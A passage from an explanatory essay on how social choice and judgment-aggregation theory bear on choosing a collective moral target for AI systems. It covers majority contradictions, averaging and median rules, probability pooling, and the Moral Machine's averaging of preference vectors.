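Sometimes there is a good reason for the order. List's example is constitutional law, which takes priority over ordinary law. A developer could likewise put a few basic principles before judgments about particular replies. Without such a reason, whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. A more neutral policy is to take the largest majorities first. That would settle (a), then (c), and overturn the majority on (b). But the majorities on (b) and (c) differ by only two percentage points, so another sample of 100 people could easily reverse their order.

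Some people could also change the result by answering dishonestly. Suppose the group decides (a) and (b) first and so calls the reply wrong. The 18 people who answered no-yes-no disagree with this verdict. If nine of them pretended to reject (b), its support would fall from 58 to 49 and the group would find the reply acceptable.

A rule is immune to this kind of manipulation only if it decides each question separately and never counts extra support against an answer. Supermajority rules meet both conditions, but rules that use a fixed order do not. Dietrich and List note that people may not manipulate a rule even when they can, because they may not know how others will answer or may care about being truthful. Respondents to an ordinary survey rarely know enough about other people's answers to try, but members of an organised campaign might in a well-publicised consultation on an AI system's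 principles.

### Finding the nearest consistent profile

A third method is to compare every consistent profile with everyone's answers and choose the one with the fewest total disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to computer science, where researchers use similar methods to merge conflicting databases. In the survey of 100 people, the contradictory majority profile has 110 disagreements. The middle column of this table gives the totals for the four consistent profiles.

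| Profile | Disagreements on all three questions | Disagreements on (a) and (b) only |
|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | 130 | **70** |
| yes-no-no | **126** | 86 |
| no-yes-no | 154 | 114 |
| no-no-no | 170 | 130 |

The nearest profile is yes-no-no. On this view, the reply deceives the user, but deception that helps isn't always wrong, so the reply is acceptable. The method treats people equally and doesn't rank principles above cases. It returns the majority's judgments whenever they are consistent.

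The result depends on how one counts disagreements. The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected that the usual method counts some of them twice. People who answered yes-yes-yes and yes-no-no differ on two questions, but their disagreement about (c) follows from their disagreement about (b). Duddy and Piggins would count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one profile into the other, which is one in this case.

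For these three questions, their method gives the same totals as counting only (a) and (b), shown in the right-hand column. The nearest profile is then yes-yes-yes, and the reply is wrong. Their objection is convincing if people work out (c) from their other two answers. But if some people are more certain that the reply was acceptable than they are of any principle, their answer to (c) adds information and should count.

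One could also minimise the largest disagreement with any one person instead of the total. Yes-no-no and no-yes-no would then tie, because neither differs from anyone on more than two questions, while every other profile differs from someone on all three. This protects people with unusual views, but it ignores how many people hold each view, so one eccentric respondent could outweigh thousands of others.

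Minimizing total disagreements can also produce ties. When the yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no groups are the same size, as in the original example, all three profiles have the same total, so the method doesn't produce a single answer. With many linked questions, finding the nearest profile may also take an impractical amount of computation.

### Choosing a real respondent

The average-voter rule avoids much of that computation by considering only profiles that someone has submitted. It picks the respondent whose answers have the smallest total distance from everyone else's. For 1,000 respondents, this takes about half a million pairwise comparisons, however many consistent profiles the questions allow.

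In the survey of 100 people, somebody holds each of the four consistent profiles, so the average-voter rule also chooses yes-no-no if one counts disagreements on all three questions. On a long questionnaire, the nearest consistent profile may belong to no one, and the two methods can then differ. But the difference has a limit. Let $m$ be the nearest consistent profile and $D$ its total distance from all $n$ respondents. The distance between two respondents, $i$ and $j$, is no more than the distance from $i$ to $m$ plus the distance from $m$ to $j$. The average respondent's total distance from everyone is therefore at most

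$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\bigl(d(i,m)+d(m,j)\bigr)=2D.$$

The most representative respondent has no more total disagreement with the others than the average respondent does, so choosing that person at most doubles the total disagreement compared with the best possible profile.

In return, the target is a moral outlook that a real person holds. If the respondent is consistent, so is the target. The target also keeps every unanimous answer, because the chosen respondent gave that answer too. The three employees would therefore keep their pay rise. A developer could also ask the respondent about new cases, which isn't possible with a calculated profile.

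Everyone's answers help determine whose profile the group adopts, so this isn't a dictatorship in the theorems' sense. But the group adopts that person's oddities too. Someone with typical views on 49 questions may give an answer to the fiftieth that nearly everyone rejects. In a divided population, the most representative respondent will belong to one of the camps, so the target may include few of the other camp's views.

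### Narrowing the disagreement

The remaining option is to keep majority voting but stop requiring it to work for every possible combination of answers. List and Pettit describe one pattern of opinion that makes the majority's answers consistent. Suppose people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. If the number of people is odd, the person in the middle is always on the winning side. The majority's answers then match that person's, so they are consistent too.

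The 100 people can't stand in such a line, because some think the reply is deceptive but don't object to deception, and others who do object don't think the reply is deceptive. Suppose that after a discussion, the 18 people in the no-yes-no group accept that the reply deceives the user and therefore conclude that it is wrong. The 100 people now accept (a) by 90 to 10 and both (b) and (c) by 58 to 42, so the majority view is consistent even though nobody changed their mind about the ethics of deception.

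A weaker condition also prevents majority voting from producing a contradiction. For these questions, a contradiction requires people in each of the first three groups, so none can arise if any of those groups is empty. More generally, none can arise if every set of clashing statements includes two that no one accepts together.

But a developer can't assume that discussion will make people's views fit on a single scale. Some disagreements are about values, and people may disagree about several unrelated matters at once. Libertarians, for example, often side with conservatives on economics and with liberals on personal freedom, so they don't fit well on a left-right scale. Discarding respondents who don't fit would produce a consistent majority, but it would exclude people whose views are coherent.

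### What the theorems mean for AI

The theorems show that no non-dictatorial rule can decide closely linked questions one at a time and always give complete, consistent results. They don't rule out a collective moral target. A developer has the answers of an actual population and can check whether the majority answers are consistent with one another. If they are, they need no correction. Otherwise, the nearest consistent profile and the most representative respondent are both coherent targets that take everyone's answers into account.

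Dietrich and List's own theorem covers numerical judgments as well as yes-or-no ones. They consider independence one of the more contestable conditions, and ask why the group's view on one issue should ignore people's views on related issues. This is a good question to ask about moral judgments, since people's reasons for a verdict help show what they mean by it.

List and Pettit also suggest giving someone the authority to step in only when the group's judgments conflict. Altman described a similar arrangement when he said that he or OpenAI's board could overrule the company's written rules. Giving someone this authority would produce a definite answer, but the public would have no say in how the conflict is resolved.

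In their survey of social choice and AI alignment, Halpern and colleagues discuss another way to escape the theorems when a model chooses between responses. If people's preferences form a cycle, as with the blunt, tactful and evasive replies, a majority will prefer some other reply to whichever one the model gives. A "maximal lottery" assigns each possible reply a probability so that, on average, it does at least as well as any other lottery in majority comparisons. In this example, the model would give each reply a third of the time. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but people who ask the same question would get different answers. If a majority prefers one reply to each of the others, the model would always give that one.

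Giving up independence also makes the target depend more on which questions the developer asks. If the developer had asked the 100 people only about (a) and (b), a majority would have accepted each, and together (a) and (b) imply that the reply is wrong. Adding (c) and choosing the profile with the fewest disagreements reverses the majority's answer to (b) and makes the reply acceptable. A developer could therefore change the target by adding a question, even if nobody changed their mind.

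The greatest difficulty is that an AI system must handle cases that weren't in the survey. Halpern and colleagues stress that a model trained on human feedback must generalise to new prompts and new responses. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to match the yes-no-no profile, and the chatbot then generates a possible reply that is kind but that everyone agrees is deceptive. Of the 100 people, 58 would call this reply wrong by their own principle. But the chatbot has learned that helpful deception can be acceptable, so it may send the reply.

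The Stanford Encyclopedia describes recent work by Dietrich and List on a related problem, in which a group receives new information after forming its judgments. Suppose the 100 people learn that the original reply wasn't deceptive. They would all now answer no to (a) and (c), and the majority could consistently keep its principle against helpful deception. But updating the yes-no-no profile would give no-no-no, so the chatbot would still reject the principle, even though 58 people accept it and the contradiction that led the developer to drop it is gone. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep everyone's original answers and recalculate the target whenever the facts change.

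## Whether averaging ratings avoids the contradiction

Most of the theorems in the last section, including List and Pettit's, assume that people answer yes or no. Moral surveys usually collect ratings instead, such as how wrong an action is on a scale from 0 to 4. With an average rating, the group doesn't have to take a side on each question, so averaging may avoid the discursive dilemma, depending on how the questions are linked.

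Suppose two people judge a man who damaged a neighbour's car. On a scale from 0 to 1, they each rate how much harm he did, how much he intended it and how much blame he deserves. Both believe that blame equals harm multiplied by intent.

| | Harm | Intent | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Mean** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.2** |

Both raters calculated blame by multiplying harm by intent, but the mean profile breaks this rule. Its harm and intent ratings are both 0.6, so its blame rating should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, yet the mean blame rating is 0.2. If both raters had instead averaged harm and intent, each would have rated blame at 0.6. The mean profile would then have been 0.6 on all three questions, which fits the averaging rule.

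### The shape of the set of coherent profiles

The difference depends on the shape of the set of all coherent profiles, where each profile is a point with one coordinate for each question. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A solid ball is convex, but its surface is not, because a straight line between two points on the surface passes through the inside.

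The mean of two profiles is the point halfway between them. The mean of three lies on the line segment from the mean of the first two to the third, and so on. If the set of coherent profiles is convex, averaging coherent profiles therefore never produces an incoherent one. If it isn't convex, some pair of coherent profiles has an incoherent point between them, and a population split between those two profiles in the right proportions will have an incoherent mean.

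When blame is the average of harm and intent, the coherent profiles form a flat sheet, which is convex, so their averages stay on it, but when blame is the product, the sheet is curved and an average can fall off it. Claussen and Røisland (2005) proved a general version for committees in *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma*. Averaging always preserves a linear link, in which the conclusion is a fixed weighted sum of the premises, but any other link fails for some sets of judgments. If a conclusion depends on one premise and the link curves the same way throughout, any disagreement about the premise causes a contradiction. For example, suppose blame is the square of harm, and two people rate harm at 0.2 and 0.8. Their mean harm of 0.5 implies blame of 0.25, but their mean blame is 0.34.

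Many moral questionnaires contain no such links. On the MFQ-2, someone can score 5 on care and 1 on loyalty, or the reverse, without contradiction. Every combination of foundation scores is coherent, and so is every mean, which makes the complaint of incoherence weak against this kind of mean profile. Averaging also preserves comparisons that everyone accepts. If everyone rates stealing £1,000 as at least as wrong as stealing £10, the mean ratings will agree. Averaging can produce a contradiction when a survey asks about both the parts of a judgment and the whole, or about both principles and cases.

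Averaging can also break an all-or-nothing rule that everyone accepts. Suppose everyone agrees that a patient's consent is either fully valid or not valid at all, but in a particular case half rate its validity at 1 and half at 0. The mean is 0.5, a rating that all of them rule out.

Even a linear rule can fail if people disagree about the weights. Suppose rater 1 gives harm a weight of 0.8 and intent 0.2, while rater 2 does the opposite. With the same harm and intent ratings as before, each rates blame at 0.84. But the mean weights are both 0.5, and applying them to the mean harm and intent ratings gives 0.6. Claussen and Røisland (2010) make a similar point about central banks in *The discursive dilemma in monetary policy*. If committee members disagree about both underlying inflation and how strongly to respond to it, a linear rule for setting interest rates is no longer linear, because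 it multiplies two disputed numbers. The same problem can affect the averaging of preference vectors, which list how much each person cares about each feature of an outcome.

### How large the gap is

If blame is the product of harm ($x$) and intent ($y$), the gap has a simple formula:

$$\overline{xy} = \bar{x}\,\bar{y} + \operatorname{cov}(x,y).$$

The left side is the mean blame rating, and the first term on the right is the blame that the mean harm and intent ratings imply. The last term is the covariance of harm and intent. It is positive if people who give high harm ratings also tend to give high intent ratings. If the two ratings are uncorrelated, it is zero and the two blame values are equal. In the example it is −0.16, which is the difference between the mean blame rating of 0.2 and the implied blame of 0.36.

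In a real survey, the gap may be small. If harm and intent ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about 0.03. A developer could reasonably ignore a gap that size, whereas a contradiction between yes-or-no answers can't be small. But surveying more people won't remove the gap, because it comes from how their opinions differ, not from sampling error.

Another kind of average, the geometric mean, may fit the raters' rule better. For two ratings, it is the square root of their product. For the two raters above, it is about 0.45 for harm, 0.45 for intent and 0.2 for blame, which fits their rule exactly. But a single rating of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so one person could veto any finding of harm.

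### Theorems about graded answers

Dietrich and List give an example with the same structure as the blame case. Three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
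| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| **Average** | **103** | **30** | **about 3,016** |
| **Median** | **106** | **26** | **2,900** |

The average productivity and number of workers imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List then prove that no rule for combining such answers can meet six conditions. Four carry over from the last section: the rule accepts any combination of consistent profiles (universality), always gives a consistent result (collective rationality), treats people equally (anonymity) and decides each question separately (issuewise independence). The other two are:

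- Pairwise neutrality: when the group is split between two profiles, the rule doesn't favour either one because of its content.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if someone switches to the group's profile, the group's profile doesn't change.

The theorem applies whenever three or more answers clash only when taken together.

Averaging violates the last condition. If half of a group answers 10 and half answers 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who answered 10 switches to that average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that averaging must produce contradictions. When the link between answers is linear, averaging meets the other five conditions. Rubinstein and Fishburn showed in *Algebraic aggregation theory* (1986) that when three or more numerical answers have a linear link, weighted averages are essentially the only question-by-question rules that always respect it.

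Dietrich and List insist on reinforcement monotonicity because any rule without it lets someone manipulate the result. With averaging, a person who would honestly rate an action 3, but thinks others are too lenient, can raise the mean by answering 5. In a survey of 1,000 people this would add only 0.002, but 100 people doing it together would add 0.2.

Another theorem treats ratings as degrees of truth. Suppose that "he did harm" and "he intended it" together imply "he is to blame". In *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, Duddy and Piggins (2009) consider several rules, each setting a minimum degree of truth for the conclusion when the premises are only partly true.

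| The conclusion must be at least as true as ... | Minimum for each rater | Minimum for the mean profile |
|---|---|---|
| the less true premise | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| the product of the premises | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| the sum of the premises minus 1 (or zero, if that is higher) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both raters rated blame at 0.2 and so satisfy all three rules, but their mean rating of 0.2 satisfies only the third.

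Duddy and Piggins show that this is part of a wider pattern. For densely linked statements, such as two claims and their combination, they consider rules that decide each statement separately and, when everyone has the same profile, return that profile. Under the first two minimums, such rules always give someone a veto, so if that person rates a statement 0, the group must too. The geometric mean gives everyone a veto. Under the third minimum, some rules give no one a veto, including averaging, but two half-true premises can then support a completely false conclusion. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the ratings mean, and a developer shouldn't adopt the third minimum just because it lets averaging avoid the contradiction.

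In *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics*, Fermüller says that most results about graded judgments are negative, but finds more ways to reach consistent outcomes when people rate how far they agree that something should be the case. This may help with moral surveys, which contain many such statements.

### Averaging probabilities

People can also say how likely they think a statement is to be true. Taking a weighted average of their probabilities is called linear pooling, which Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) describe in *Opinion Pooling* as the most intuitive way to combine them. The result is always a coherent set of probabilities because the laws of probability are linear. For instance, if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, and averaging preserves sums.

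Linear pooling therefore removes the contradiction from the chatbot example, in which three equal groups disagreed about whether a kind reply to a user's short story was wrong. If everyone is certain of their answers, averaging gives a probability of two-thirds that the reply deceives the user, two-thirds that helpful deception is wrong, and one-third that the reply is wrong. One person could coherently hold all three probabilities.

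Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, point out a sharp difference between pooling probabilities and voting. They consider a group that decides densely linked statements separately and keeps any certainty that everyone shares. If people give probabilities, the group must take a weighted average of them (linear pooling), but if people answer yes or no, it must always adopt the same person's answers (a dictatorship).

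However, linear pooling can lose a judgment that everyone shares. Suppose two people consider whether a chatbot user means harm and whether the information requested is available elsewhere, and both think the two questions are unrelated. The first person gives each a probability of 0.8, and so gives 0.64 to both being true. The second gives each 0.2, and so gives 0.04 to both. The averages are 0.5 for each and 0.34 for both, but if the questions were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.25.

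If a chatbot with the averaged probabilities learned that the user meant harm, it would raise its probability that the information was available elsewhere from 0.5 to 0.68. Neither person would treat the user's intent as evidence about availability. If each person updated their own probabilities before they were averaged, the result would stay at 0.5. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists both effects as standard objections to linear pooling.

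Geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities and rescales the results, gives the same answer whether people learn new facts before or after pooling. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that the pooled probability of "A or B" may differ from the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B, even when A and B can't both happen. No formula avoids both this fault and a dependence on when people learn the facts, unless it adopts one person's probabilities.

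The same paper reports that the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek argued in reply that a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and so needn't behave like one. This is a good defence of the pool as a summary of opinion, but a less convincing one for an alignment target, because the chatbot would act on the pooled probabilities as if they were its own beliefs.

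A better defence is that someone who doesn't know which of the two people to trust should treat evidence of harmful intent as a sign that the first person is more reliable. The first person also thought the information was probably available elsewhere, so it makes sense to raise that probability too. But this works only for questions of fact, on which one person can turn out to be the better judge. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a way of giving people a say, but not epistemically, as the best route to the truth.

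### From averages to decisions

A chatbot eventually has to act, and the contradiction can return when it does. Suppose it accepts any statement with an average probability above one half. In the short story example, it would accept that the reply deceives the user and that helpful deception is wrong, but deny that the reply is wrong, just as the majority did. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average is the share of people who say yes, so accepting statements above one half is the same as majority voting.

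Averaging ratings can produce the contradiction with only two people, whereas an inconsistent majority needs at least three. The two people who judged the damaged car are an example, if any rating above 0.5 counts as a yes. Rater 1 says that the man did harm but didn't intend it, and rater 2 says that he intended harm but didn't do much. Both conclude that he isn't to blame. But their mean ratings imply that he did harm, intended it and isn't to blame.

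A contradiction can also arise without averaging. Someone who is 60% sure of each of two unrelated claims is only 36% sure of both, so if she rounded each probability to a yes or no, she would accept each claim but deny that both are true. It is sensible to keep the averages as numbers and apply a threshold only once, to the quantity that decides the action.

We still have to choose between averaging the blame ratings and calculating blame from the average harm and intent ratings. In the car example, the first method gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.36, so they lead to opposite decisions if the threshold for a reprimand is 0.3. This is the numerical version of the choice between conclusion-based and premise-based voting. In their model of interest-rate decisions, Claussen and Røisland found that working from the premises usually gave better results when committee members disagreed about how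 the economy works, unless the members were very overconfident. But economic forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and there is no comparable way to check how much weight intent should get.

Rounding to the nearest point on a scale can also break a link. If a total score is the sum of two ratings, mean ratings of 2.4 and 2.4 give a mean total of 4.8, but these round to 2, 2 and 5. Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, show how to check whether any rule could do better when answers must come from a fixed list. For densely linked questions with five possible ratings, checking the rules for groups of up to five people is enough. If no non-dictatorial rule that decides each question separately and keeps unanimous answers works for these groups, none works for larger groups either.

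### What the numbers on a rating scale mean

Answers such as "slightly agree" and "strongly agree" are ordered categories with unknown distances between them, though the calculations so far have taken their numerical values as given. Dietrich and List explain that averaging makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary. Average temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit agree after conversion because each scale is a linear function of the other, but averages of earthquake strength on a linear and a logarithmic scale don't.

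Suppose three people rate how wrong two actions are, using five categories from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". Changing the scores assigned to these categories can change which action has the higher mean.

| | Ratings | Mean with scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with scores −1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Breaking a promise | 1, 4, 5 | **3.33** | 2.67 |

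The second set of scores treats the step from "not at all wrong" to the next category as three times as large as the others. The white lie is now worse on average, although nobody has changed their answers. Researchers can check whether a change of scores could reverse the order of two means. It cannot if, at every point on the scale, at least as many people rate one action at or above that point as rate the other there. The white lie and the broken promise fail this test, because more people rate the lie at 2 or above but more rate the promise at 4 or above.

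The choice of scores also affects whether a mean profile is coherent. Suppose one person rates harm at 1 and intent at 0, another does the opposite, and both set blame at the average of the two, 0.5. The mean profile of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 fits their rule. If researchers square all the scores, the order of the categories stays the same, but the mean profile becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. This breaks the rule, which requires blame of 0.5 when translated into the new scores. So when ratings are ordered categories, a claim that the mean profile is coherent is only as well supported as the choice of numbers for those categories.

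People also use scales differently. Suppose one person rates lying 5 and promise-breaking 1, while three others rate lying 3 and promise-breaking 4. Lying has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3.25, although three of the four people consider promise-breaking worse. The first person may feel more strongly than the others, or she may just tend to use the ends of the scale. Researchers could stretch everyone's answers to cover the same range, but that would erase real differences in strength of feeling.

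Uher (2022), in *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems*, doubts that ratings count as measurement. Respondents have to decide what a broadly worded question refers to, weigh different situations and fit their overall judgment into one category, so two people who tick the same box may mean different things. Uher also notes that questionnaire designers often shuffle the questions and tell respondents not to think for too long, partly to stop them cross-checking their answers. Some individual profiles may therefore be incoherent before they are averaged, in which case convexity does not guarantee a coherent average.

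### What the median fixes

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. It depends only on the order of the categories, so rescoring can't change which category it picks. In the example above, the median with either set of scores is 3 for the white lie and 4 for breaking a promise. The median also has a democratic rationale, since a majority thinks it isn't too high and a majority thinks it isn't too low.

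A few absurd answers barely affect the median. Dietrich and List recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition in which around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would barely have changed the median. Someone whose honest rating is already above the median also can't raise it by exaggerating.

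But the median doesn't guarantee consistency. In the table of experts, the median estimates of productivity and number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. When answers are yes or no, the median is the majority answer, so the discursive dilemma applies to it.

The median can also give inconsistent results when the conclusion is a linear function of the premises, a case in which the mean is always consistent. Claussen and Røisland give an example in which the conclusion is the sum of two premises. Three people rate the premises at (2, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their conclusions are 5, 5 and 3. The median rating of each premise is 2, and these add up to 4, but the median conclusion is 5.

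| Link between the answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One premise, linear | always consistent | always consistent |
| One premise, rising curve | can fail | always consistent |
| Several premises, linear | always consistent | can fail |
| Several premises, not linear | can fail | can fail |

Dietrich and List suggest two ways to make the median consistent. One is to take the median rating for each premise and calculate the conclusion from those medians. This requires agreement about which questions are the premises, and people could still influence the conclusion by misreporting their views on the premises. The other is to use the median only when people can be arranged in a line, as in the last section, but here every rating must steadily rise or steadily fall along the line. The median profile is then that of the person in the middle, though moral opinions in general are unlikely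 to fit such a line.

The median can also be unstable in a divided population. If 51 people rate an action 2 and 49 rate it 5, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.47. If two people then change their rating from 2 to 5, the median jumps to 5, while the mean rises only to 3.53.

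## Averaging people's preferences inside AI systems

A developer can handle cases that weren't in a survey by estimating each person's preference vector (the weights they give to the features of an outcome), averaging the vectors, and scoring new cases with the average. The clearest attempt to build a moral decision-maker this way used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail.

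### The Moral Machine system

Each session on the website presented 13 dilemmas. In one, the car would kill either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of each type there were.

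Write $x$ for an outcome's list of features and $\beta_i$ for person $i$'s preference vector. The person's score for the outcome is $\beta_i \cdot x$, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers assumed that people tend to choose the outcome with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. They fitted a vector to each person's choices and took the mean:

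$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i.$$

A car with this system would choose the outcome with the highest $\bar{\beta} \cdot x$. The researchers averaged the models in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run more than a million of them separately.

To test this shortcut, they compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with a vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. So the shortcut loses little, but the match doesn't show that the individual models were accurate. Each voter had made only about 14 choices on average. In a simulation with just ten features, vectors learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. With 23 features and 14 choices, many different vectors will usually fit a person's answers perfectly.

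Noothigattu and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept, for use only when a car had no technical or legal way out of the dilemma. Some of these researchers then applied the approach to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part. Many made up to 100 choices each, enough for the models to predict roughly 90% of their decisions. Other researchers asked whether averaging preference vectors was fair.

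### What a 30% minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging people's preference vectors can give a minority less than its share of influence, even though it seems to give everyone an equal say. They imagined two groups and gave every member of a group the same preference vector, of length 1. The angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree, from 0° for complete agreement to 180° for complete opposition.

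When a group compares outcomes $x$ and $y$, it prefers $y$ if its vector is less than 90° from the difference $y - x$. Suppose this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ that are an angle $\varphi$ apart then disagree in a share $\varphi/180°$ of cases, so their level of agreement is

$$\rho(\theta_i, \theta_j) = \frac{\pi - \cos^{-1}(\theta_i \cdot \theta_j)}{\pi} = 1 - \frac{\varphi}{180°}.$$

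If the majority's vector is (1, 0) and a 30% minority's is (0, 1), the vectors are 90° apart and the groups disagree in half of all cases. The mean vector is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2° from the majority's. The minority wins a dispute when the mean vector gives its answer rather than the majority's, which happens in 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputes.

When the majority's and minority's vectors are 150° apart, the minority's vector is (−0.87, 0.5) and the mean is (0.44, 0.15). The mean is 18.8° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins only 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of disputes. The table gives the results for other angles.

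| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins | All cases decided as the minority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging cancels out opposed weights, and most of what remains reflects the larger group. The minority therefore wins its smallest share of disputes when it disagrees most with the majority.

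This minority still does better under averaging than under a majority vote on each case, where it would win nothing. Picking one person's vector at random, which the next section discusses, would give it exactly 30% of disputes. The averaging figures also assume vectors of equal length. If the minority's members cared twice as much, doubling the length of their vector, they would win about 45% of disputes at 90°. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, a vector's length depends on how predictable the person's choices are, so someone who answers consistently counts for more.

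Averaging can also produce a vector that resembles no voter's, because opposing weights cancel. Suppose half of voters give a weight of 1 to sparing pedestrians rather than passengers, the other half give it −1, and everyone gives a weight of 0.1 to sparing the young. The mean weights are 0 and 0.1. The system would ignore whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers and decide by age alone, although every voter considers age less important.

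### When people misreport their preferences

Feffer and colleagues also asked what happens if each group can report any vector of length 1 and wants the mean to be as close as possible to its true preferences. The majority can always report a vector that cancels the minority's influence. In the 90° case, it can report (0.90, −0.43), which is its true vector rotated 25.4° away from the minority's. If the minority reports honestly, the mean is (0.63, 0), which points exactly in the majority's true direction.

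The minority can't improve on this by changing its report, so neither group has a reason to change. Whenever such a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists when the groups are almost completely opposed and similar in size. For a 30% minority, the limit is an angle of about 155°. Beyond that, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to misreport their preferences, because they were answering a study of how people judge dilemmas. Misreporting is a bigger risk in a public consultation on how an AI system should behave. Members of a group wouldn't have to coordinate if they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the mean. Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to misreport in this two-group case, but the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone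 were honest.

### The case for averaging

The best-known argument for adding up people's preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles and guaranteed outcomes in a way that meets the usual conditions for maximising expected utility. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

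Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply this theorem to AI. One of them, Ariel Procaccia, also worked on the Moral Machine system. If each person's utility is linear in the features, with weights $w_i$ for how much each person counts, then

$$\sum_i w_i(\beta_i \cdot x) = \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\beta_i\Bigr)\cdot x.$$

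Scoring an outcome with the weighted mean vector is therefore the same as adding up everyone's weighted utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model of this kind produces the most total welfare if it always chooses the option that scores higher under the weighted mean vector. They also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, which would answer part of Feffer and colleagues' complaint.

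The mean vector also never overrides a unanimous choice between two options. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then $\beta_i \cdot (x - y)$ is positive for every person, and so is its average. Premise-based voting can override a unanimous choice, as it did when the three employees lost their pay rise. Each option gets a single score, so the system's preferences can't form a Condorcet cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the scores use more information than people's rankings.

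This guarantee assumes people agree about the facts. In the last section, averaging two raters' weights and their factual estimates separately gave a lower blame rating than the rating both had given. A system that averaged this way could withhold a reprimand both raters supported. The Moral Machine avoided this problem by stating the facts of each dilemma.

### What the argument needs

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, she still ranks every gamble the same way, but she counts ten times as much in the sum. Someone has to decide how to compare one person's utilities with another's. Giving every vector a length of 1, as Feffer and colleagues do, treats everybody as caring equally overall, which may be a fair convention but isn't based on measuring how much each person cares.

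A statistical model can set the scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. A person who feels strongly but answers carelessly would then seem nearly indifferent. Asking people how strongly they prefer one option to another only partly helps. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that this information fixes utilities up to a constant. But if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their answers don't show how a good poem compares with good code. Their answers also don't show whether one person's "strongly prefer" means as much as another's.

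Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, arguing that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves establish what a machine ought to do. If a culture values the members of some ethnic group less, a system that averages its preferences will give them less weight. Designers can leave ethnicity out of the dilemmas, but that is itself an ethical choice. Kim and colleagues also argue that the "utility" in these models measures only what people prefer, which may reflect prejudice, whereas classical utilitarians add up something they consider good in itself, such as happiness.

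Noothigattu and colleagues partly answered the objection by saying that society needs some way to decide when even ethicists can't agree on the principles. This is a reason to use a fair procedure, but they would still have to show that averaging is one. The objection applies to any target taken directly from a survey, whether it uses means, medians or majorities.

### Why RLHF does not deliver the average

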